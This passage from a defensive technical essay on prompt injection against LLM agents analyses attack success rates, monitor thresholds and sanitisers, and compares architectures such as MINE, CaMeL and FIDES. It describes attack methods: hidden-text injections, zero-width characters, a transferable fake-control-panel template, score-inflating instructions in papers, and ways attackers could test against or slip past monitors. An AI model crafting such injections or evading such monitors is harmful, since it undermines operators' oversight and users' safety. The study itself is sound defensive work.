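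These rates are also not forecasts for real systems. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks on a single turn. But the attempts include beginners' experiments and early drafts, so a skilled attacker might do better than the average. Participants also divided their effort unevenly among models and scenarios.

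### When attempts are not independent

If each of k attempts has the same chance p of success but the attempts are not independent, the chance of at least one success can be anywhere from p to k·p (capped at 100%). For 100 attempts at 0.5%, the range is 0.5% to 50%. The bottom of the range applies if the attacker repeatedly sends the same email to a system that always gives it the same verdict and response. The expected number of successes is k·p in every case, or 0.5 in this example, but strongly related attempts tend to produce either no successes or many.

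Targets that differ in difficulty also make the formula too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent and all targets were alike, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The results fit much better if we assume that 37% of the targets can never be broken and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of success, which gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures of easy and hard targets could fit as well, so this doesn't prove that any target was impossible to break.

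The competition shows a similar pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one attack should have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in only 13. Uneven effort explains some of the shortfall, but the scenarios probably also differed in difficulty.

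Once an attacker finds wording that works, though, later attempts are much more likely to succeed than average. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. One template, presenting the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, succeeded with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An operator who has suffered one undetected success therefore can't assume that the next attempt has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding.

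LLMail-Inject recorded how many submissions teams made before their first success. The table gives these counts, averaged over the four levels of the main phase.

| Detector | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 |
| TaskTracker | 159 | 519 |
| Language-model judge | 506 | 948 |

If every attempt had the same probability of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean. The actual standard deviations are much larger, which suggests a few very long searches among many short ones. The mean of 506 does not imply a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt, because the figures count only teams that eventually succeeded. At the fourth level, where the attack also had to obtain a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried it against GPT-4o-mini beat the text classifier, but only 32% beat the judge. The averages therefore leave out more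 failures against the judge than against the classifier, and understate the judge's advantage.

The value of p also depends on the attacker. In the Google DeepMind study *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that every target model was less resistant to more capable automated attackers.

### Stopping the attacker after a flag

The contest did not penalize failed attempts, so a team could make hundreds of them. But if an operator closes an account after the monitor flags a document it sent, the attacker has to succeed before the first flag.

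Let f be the probability that the monitor flags an attempt and u the probability of an undetected success. If neither happens, the attacker tries again with the same odds. An undetected success comes on attempt i with probability (1 − f − u)^(i−1)·u, and adding these up over all attempts gives

u / (u + f).

Suppose the monitor flags half of all attempts, and 0.5% of attempts work on the model whether or not the monitor flags them. Then u, the chance that an attempt works and isn't flagged, is 0.5 × 0.005, or 0.0025. The attacker's chance of an undetected success before the first flag is at most 0.0025/0.5025, or about 0.5%, however many attempts they make. If the operator only blocks the flagged documents and lets the attacker continue, the chance is 22% after 100 attempts, and the attacker will almost certainly succeed eventually.

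However, false alarms stop honest senders too. If the monitor flags 1% of clean documents, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of losing their account. The operator can wait for several flags before acting. If the account closes at the r-th flag, the attacker succeeds before then with probability 1 − (f/(f + u))^r.

| Flags that close the account | Attacker succeeds first | Honest sender loses the account within 100 documents |
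|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Waiting for the fifth flag protects almost all honest senders and still leaves the attacker little chance. The last column assumes that false alarms are independent, so it is too optimistic for a sender whose normal writing resembles an attack.

All of this requires the operator to trace the attempts to one source. If an attacker uses a new email address or web domain for every attempt, a flag blocks only that address or domain, and the chance of success returns to 1 − (1 − u)^k. If the attacker uses each account until its first flag, each account gives a 0.5% chance, so a success takes about 200 accounts on average. Getting that many is hard if each account requires a verified identity, but easy if new accounts are free. Tracing attempts to one source also lets the operator add up suspicion scores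 that are individually too low for a flag, as in the batch version of the square root law.

An attacker can also test attacks where the operator can't see them. When Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on one model and use it on another, leaving few failed attempts for the operator's monitor to flag. Testing on an easy target helps much less. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker gains most from access to the same reading model and monitor that the operator uses, because the attempts that would have raised flags then happen in private.

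### Reading the rates in system cards

Some system cards, the documents in which developers publish test results for their models, now give attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reported such figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, so a single rate for the whole model would hide the difference between settings.

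The formula predicts that 200 independent attempts, each with a 17.8% chance of success, would succeed at least once with a probability very close to 100%. The rate in the screen tests was lower, which also shows that some targets are harder than others. An operator who used the formula would therefore overestimate the risk after 200 attempts, while one who reported only the single-attempt rate would understate the risk from a persistent attacker by a factor of more than four.

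Later models resist prompt injection better. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the Wilson interval, the success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.9%. In Gray Swan's more general test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, that would mean about 0.13% per attempt and 13% after 100. The figure for 100 attempts would be lower if a few weak scenarios caused most of the successes, and higher if the attacker learned from failures. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

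The improvement since 2025 is large, although the tests differ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts and more than 60,000 successes, some of which used direct chat instead of planted text. The organisers replayed a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. A single query made the models violate their rules in 20 to 60% of scenarios, and ten queries did so in nearly all scenarios for most models.

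For an operator, the most useful published figures come from tests that run the model and its safeguards together, because they already include any correlation between their failures. Anthropic ran such tests on browser agents, giving an adaptive automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. For Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, so the old safeguards stopped few of the attacks that would have worked on the model alone. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%.

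These percentages are shares of attacks, so they don't show how many environments the attacker eventually broke. At 1.4% per attempt, 100 independent attempts on each environment would succeed at least once in 76% of environments. If the successes were concentrated in a few weak environments, the share could be as low as 1.4%. The operator needs to know which case is closer to the truth, because it can fix or switch off a few weak environments, but a small weakness everywhere calls for a limit on attempts.

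## Choosing the design of the monitor

The operator can reduce undetected successes by improving the detector, and also by choosing what the monitor sees, what text reaches the reading model and what that model can do if the monitor misses an injection. It makes sense to take these decisions in order, because an early mistake can undo later work. For example, a carefully set threshold is useless if the monitor never receives the injected text.

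### Give the monitor the reading model's view

The monitor should score the exact string the reading model will process, after software extracts the text from a PDF or strips the markup from a web page. A monitor that checks the original file may flag an instruction the model will never receive, or miss one that appears only after conversion.

The monitor also shouldn't fetch its own copy of a page, because that copy may differ from the one the model reads. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the pages behind 4,608 injections in page elements, and 1,583 of the instructions (34%) were gone. Much of this may have been ordinary editing, such as removing expired job listings. The researchers also checked by hand in a normal browser, because a site can serve automated browsers a different page. Such a site could show the monitor a clean page and the reading model an injected one.

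The operator can then compare the string the model receives with what a person sees, for example by rendering the page and running character recognition on the image. This comparison doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the text, whereas separate checks for each method would miss any new method until someone added a check for it. Khodayari and colleagues counted 2,397 injections in colours close to the background, 1,860 behind another element and 1,802 outside the visible area, and many used several methods at once.

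Hidden text alone is weak evidence, because clean pages contain plenty of it, such as comments and data for search engines. A difference between the views should therefore raise a passage's score without triggering an alarm by itself. An instruction in hidden text is much rarer, so comparing the views gives the monitor a trait with a high Fisher information I, in the square root law's terms.

Invisible characters also raise a text's token count, which a program can measure. When Khan and Akhil P put a zero-width space after every character of a text, the fine-tuned version of the decision encoder Laya lost 72% of its correct answers. Across 16 kinds of character edit, larger losses went with higher token counts (rank correlation 0.96). A monitor can flag text that has far more tokens than its visible characters would produce.

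The reading model's own warnings cannot replace a monitor. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of runs and small open models in 5%. In six runs, a model recognised the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

The main drawback is that rendering every page and running character recognition on it is slow and produces errors on formulas and figures. The comparison also does nothing against an instruction in plain sight. To check that the monitor and the reading model still receive the same content, the operator can plant a harmless test string in a comment, in white text and in a file's metadata. The design has failed if the string ever reaches the reading model without reaching the monitor.

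### Set the threshold for whole documents

Each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm, so the limit on the false-alarm rate should apply to the whole document. The operator can collect clean documents from the source the monitor will guard, group them by length and record the highest window score in each document. Suppose the threshold for a group is the highest score among its n clean documents. A new clean document is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score of all n + 1, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). A limit of 1% requires 99 clean documents per group, and a limit of 0.1% requires 999.

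This method works even if the scores of neighbouring windows are related, which the usual formula doesn't account for. But it requires new documents to resemble the old ones, and thresholds tend to fail when they don't, as Khan and Akhil P's did.

Larger windows reduce the number of windows to check, but a short instruction makes up a smaller share of the window it is in. If the longest instruction worth catching has L words, windows of W words have to start at most W − L + 1 words apart so that the whole instruction fits inside at least one window. For the 140-word manuscript prompt, 300-word windows can start at most 161 words apart, so an 8,000-word paper needs 49 windows. With 600-word windows it needs only 18, but the nine-word prompt makes up 1.5% of a window instead of 3%. An operator who knows the shortest instruction that works on the reading model can test which window size catches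 it more often within the same budget.

The monitor should also add up scores across documents from one source. Suppose clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker's documents score 0.5 higher on average, too little to notice in a single document. Over 36 documents, the total shifts by 0.5·√36, or 3 standard deviations, and at a 1% false positive rate the monitor catches the attacker 75% of the time. But if the attacker sends 1,000 clean documents first, the same 36 documents shift the total by only 0.56 standard deviations.

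Quality engineers handle this with a cumulative sum. After each document, the monitor adds the score minus 0.25 to a running total and resets the total to zero if it turns negative, so a long clean history can't offset later suspicious documents. If scores are independent and normally distributed, an alarm set at a total of 8 goes off about once in 740 documents from a clean source. It catches the attacker in this example after about 29 documents on average.

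This design requires a record of scores for every sender, which raises privacy questions and doesn't help with senders who have no history. It is a warning sign if the false alarm rate departs from the budget in one length group or for one kind of sender. An overall average can hide this, so a person should regularly check a sample of flags from each group.

### Alter the text before the model reads it

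A monitor can also change a document instead of judging it, as the censor did with the telegram. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that when the sender and receiver share no secret key, the number of errors needed to break a hidden channel grows no faster than √n, where n is the length of the cover. If 100 errors are enough in 10,000 positions and the number grows as √n, then 1,000 are enough in a million, and the share that the monitor has to change falls from 1% to 0.1%. So spreading a message over a longer cover makes it less robust. The law applies even to a single message of constant length.

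A majority vote illustrates the idea. The receiver reads "yes" if more than half of n bits are 1. To look innocent, the sender has to keep the number of ones close to what chance produces, which is n/2 with a standard deviation of √n/2. A warden who knows the rule can therefore usually reverse the answer by flipping on the order of √n/2 bits, or 50 in 10,000 and 500 in a million. If the sender and receiver had a key that secretly reversed the meaning of some bits, the warden wouldn't know which bits to flip, and the flips would mostly cancel out. This fits Li and Craver's law, which does not apply when the sender and receiver share a key in advance. They report that the law does hold when the warden can only add random noise. The majority vote doesn't explain this, because random flips would mostly cancel out there too.

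According to Li and Craver, an active warden can indefinitely delay the first exchange of a key while introducing a vanishingly small share of errors. This result is most useful against coded messages between cooperating models that have not yet agreed on a key.

A plainly worded instruction has no key either, so in one sense the law applies to it too. Deleting 11 words removes the request for a score from a paper of any length. But the warden has to know which 11 words to delete, which is the original detection problem. The law guarantees only that a small set of damaging changes exists. A program that rewrites the whole text may not make any of them, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning, including the instruction. "Please give this paper a score of 9 out of 9" could become "This paper deserves the top mark", which changes most of the words but keeps the demand. If a language model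 does the paraphrasing, it may also obey the instruction.

Khan and Akhil P found a similar contrast, though their sanitiser edits text by fixed rules instead of paraphrasing it. The broader of their two versions removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters, and deletes sentences that are duplicates or match a list of suspicious phrasings. On fine-tuned Laya, it cut the share of right answers lost to Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 1.5%. Injected sentences still succeeded on 15.5% of items, down from 36.8%. The researchers wrote this version with these types of attack in mind, so it would probably do worse against others.

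Clean accuracy changed by at most about half a point either way. However, floods of filler text did more damage with the sanitiser than without it (26.6% against 21.6%). The researchers also tried renaming Laya's options to A, B and C, so that a name in the text would not match any option. This reduced the success rate of injected sentences to 26.0% but raised the success rate of altered descriptions and decoy options from 6.1% to 15.5%.

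An operator should judge an alteration by running known injections through it and counting how many the reading model still follows. Searching the altered text for the original wording would miss any instruction that had been paraphrased.

### Keep only what the task needs

If the user asks one question about a long document, the model may need only a few passages. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, use this to remove injections without trying to recognise them. Their filter splits the text at sentence boundaries into passages of at least 50 characters. A small model turns the user's question and each passage into vectors of length 1, so that texts with similar meanings have similar directions. MINE then looks for the set of passages C that maximises

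−½·ln(1 − s²) − α·Var(C).

Here s is the cosine similarity between the question and the average direction of the selected passages, and Var(C) is the passages' mean squared distance from that average. The weight α is 0.4. Phan and colleagues derive the first term as the mutual information between question and passages under a Gaussian approximation, but in practice it is a rescaled similarity score. The second term penalises passages that differ from the rest.

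Suppose the selected passages have s = 0.8 and a variance of 0.2, which makes the objective 0.51 − 0.08, or 0.43. If adding an off-topic advertisement lowers s to 0.75 and raises the variance to 0.4, the objective falls to 0.25, so MINE leaves the advertisement out. Trying every set would take too long because n passages have 2ⁿ subsets, so MINE gives each passage a weight, adjusts all the weights in 20 small steps and keeps the passages with the highest weights, 5 from a short text or 40 from a long one.

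Adding the variance term cut the attack success rate from 12.0% to 0.5% on short texts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Simply keeping the five passages most similar to the question let through 7.6% of attacks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.6% for MINE.

Phan and colleagues tested long contexts by expanding 694 short question-and-answer texts to about 4,000 words each. They tried five fixed kinds of attack on three models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 73 to 87% of the time on average, depending on the model. With MINE, the success rate was at most 3.31% for every combination of model and attack.

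In the next test, the attacker had full knowledge of the algorithm and its settings, and planted two passages that matched the document's topic, one near each end. The attack's success rate against the 70-billion-parameter model rose to 23.20% on long texts, and the model answered 65% of questions correctly. On the short versions, the attack succeeded only 4.76% of the time. MINE keeps more passages from long texts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from length alone.

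An operator has to measure usefulness as well as security. In the same long-text test, one of the rival defences, a trained detector that deletes what it flags, allowed no attacks, but the model then answered only 23% of questions correctly because the detector had removed the answers along with the injections.

MINE barely lowered accuracy on clean short texts, from 92.5% to 92.2%. Its main drawback is in tasks that need the whole document, such as a summary or a review, because 40 passages may be only a fifth of a 4,000-word text. Phan and colleagues also warn that code and tables don't split neatly into passages.

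A more basic weakness of a relevance filter is that it may miss on-topic injections. The fixed attacks mostly asked for something unrelated to the question, such as an advertisement for shoes. But a request for a high score is relevant to reviewing a paper, and new bank details are relevant to paying an invoice, so MINE would probably keep both. The share of on-topic test injections that survive the filter, measured separately from the off-topic ones, is therefore a useful warning sign.

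### Limit what a missed instruction can do

Some designs accept that the model will sometimes read an injection, and they limit what the injection can do. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside content, and writes a short program to carry out the request. To email a colleague a summary of some meeting notes, the program might fetch the notes, have them summarised and send the result. A second, quarantined model writes the summary but has no tools. An injection in the notes can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

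A hidden instruction could corrupt the data even in a legitimate step. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026), and checks these labels before each tool call. For instance, a policy could stop the program from emailing private notes to someone who isn't allowed to read them.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. The Wilson interval puts the true success rate of such attacks at 0.6% or less. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack, while two less restrictive defences each completed 59. CaMeL is also slow. It took 26.6 seconds per run in *Agent-Sentry* (2026), compared with 4.3 seconds for that paper's own system.

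Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures occurred because the model commits to a program before it has seen any data, which accounts for much of the lost usefulness. If a tool's result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in the program. The strongest models lost less usefulness, presumably because they are better at anticipating which steps a task might need.

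A designer can also easily lose the guarantee by accident. Peters-Gill and colleagues built systems in which one CaMeL agent delegates work to others. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent pasted untrusted text into its request to another, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Sending data through a separate channel eliminated these cases but further reduced the number of tasks completed.

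*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found another gap when it ran CaMeL without policy checks. The user asked the privileged model to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the model wrote a loop that could carry out any instructions in the file. The program did what the user asked, but that request let the file's contents determine the program's actions.

Agents that operate a screen are even harder to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs with branches for what might appear on the screen. The programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add actions, but they could choose among the branches. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because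 its plan included closing such notices.

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is less rigid. It keeps the usual loop, in which the model plans its next step after each result. FIDES replaces untrusted text with a variable name, and the model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text. If the model opens the variable, FIDES treats everything the model does afterwards as influenced by untrusted data, and the policy blocks consequential actions.

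The design limits how much information untrusted data can pass to the planner. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if an email asks for a meeting. A quarantined model reads the email and may return only yes or no, so the email can pass at most one bit to the planner. A choice among three actions passes at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Unlike the safe payload under the square root law, this limit doesn't depend on the length of the cover or on what a monitor can detect. But the bits add up over repeated questions, and a single bit is enough for an attack if it decides whether to pay an invoice. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so its practical value is uncertain.

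With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections genuinely succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. FIDES with checks also completed fewer tasks, about 50% compared with the ordinary agent's 84%, averaged equally over the four sets of tasks. The FIDES paper says it completes 8% more tasks, but that comparison is with an ordinary agent under the same checks, which completed about 42%. The gap between FIDES with checks and the unchecked agent was smaller with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Some of the loss is intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent.

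An operator should worry if staff keep requesting exceptions or if users approve blocked actions without reading them. Either habit restores the attacker's access without changing the reported security figures.

None of this protects an agent that peer-reviews papers. A hidden instruction in a paper can do harm by changing the agent's rating, without any unauthorised tool call. CaMeL and FIDES would both let the quarantined model write a glowing review and let that review reach the intended recipient.

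### Test on attacks the defence has never met

Developers usually know the attacks in their own test set, which makes a defence look better than it is. Khan and Akhil P measured this effect with a first, narrower sanitiser, which they wrote using only four families of attack. They recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of its code before running any tests on other families, so that they couldn't adjust it later. On fine-tuned Laya, the sanitiser cut the success rate of the injected sentences it was built from by 72%, from 22.9% to 6.5%, but that of new kinds of injected sentence by only 27%, from 36.8% to 27.0%. These figures come from a small decision model and may not carry over to chat models.

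Training generalised better than rules. The researchers fine-tuned Laya on examples of the same four families and compared it with a control trained on an equal number of unaltered rows. The new sentences succeeded 33% of the time against the control and 3% against the trained model. Unicode tricks and unfamiliar floods succeeded 25% of the time against the control and 20% against the trained model, so the model had mainly learned to resist sentences.

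Even the 3% figure would give an operator too much confidence. Khan and Akhil P let an attacker try 34 unfamiliar strings on each item and keep the best. Against the trained model, the strings succeeded 5% of the time on average, but choosing the best string for each item raised the success rate to 58%. With the narrow sanitiser, the figures were 18% and 84%. This attacker could see the model's output probabilities, which a real one often can't, but the gap shows that an average over fixed strings is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

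A fair test sets aside whole kinds of attack, because holding out a random tenth of the examples leaves near-copies in both the training and test data. But the developers then can't use the reserved attacks to improve the defence, and they need new ones once they have looked at the results. If the gap between the defence's performance on familiar and reserved attacks widens, the defence is memorising.

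### Detection or architecture

Researchers disagree about whether to focus on recognising attacks or on limiting their effects. Costa and colleagues argue for limiting effects, because probabilistic defences "might detect this attack but offer no guarantees", and critical uses such as banking and medicine need deterministic ones. On this view, even a 1% miss rate is too high, because an attacker can try a hundred times. They add that asking a person to confirm risky actions leads to fatigue.

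The case against separating planning from data is that it makes agents less useful. *Agent-Sentry* instead learns which sequences of actions are normal for an agent and has a language model judge the unclear cases. On AgentDojo and a related benchmark, it completed 95.1% of tasks and blocked 94.3% of attacks, while CaMeL, which does separate the two, completed 31.0% and blocked 99.3%. *Agent-Sentry* considers it reasonable to give up five points of security for 64 points of usefulness. Anthropic's browser tests also support learned safeguards, since the improved ones stopped most of the attacks that the old ones had let through.

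Leading models also have fewer failures for an architecture to prevent. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence. They caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might well succeed.

The break-even point depends on how often attacks occur and how much they cost. Let a completed task be worth v, let a successful attack cost L, and let a share π of tasks be under attack. If every unblocked attack succeeds, then moving from *Agent-Sentry* to CaMeL gives up 0.641·v per task and saves 0.05·π·L. The move pays only if

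L > 12.8·v/π.

When one task in 10,000 is under attack, architecture is a better choice than detection only if a successful attack does about 128,000 times as much harm as a completed task is worth. That threshold falls to 13 times when an attacker targets one agent so persistently that every task is under attack. Detection therefore suits routine work at a large scale, while architecture suits an agent that can move money or release secrets. Architecture will be the better choice in more cases if stronger planners recover more of the tasks it loses.

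In practice, each approach depends on the other. Foerster and colleagues concede that any defence against misleading screens will be probabilistic, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could mark a document as trusted after a classifier has passed it, but warn that this can weaken the guarantee. If an operator does this, the whole design has the same miss rate as the classifier.

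The table applies the six choices to three systems.

| Choice | Paper reviewer | Email assistant that can send or pay | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Extracted text against an image of each page | Decoded message against its visible text | The page as the model receives it against the screen |
| Threshold | By paper length | By message, with a running total for each sender | By task, because one task covers many pages |
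| Alteration | Normalise characters | Normalise characters | Remove comments and metadata the task doesn't need |
| Relevance filter | Little help, since the attack is on topic | Useful for questions, weak for payments | Useful for looking up facts |
| Limits on action | A person decides on acceptance | Fixed plan, with payees only from trusted records | Fixed plan, with a second check on what to click |
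| Reserved attacks | Reworded abstracts | False but plausible business requests | Imitation buttons and notices |
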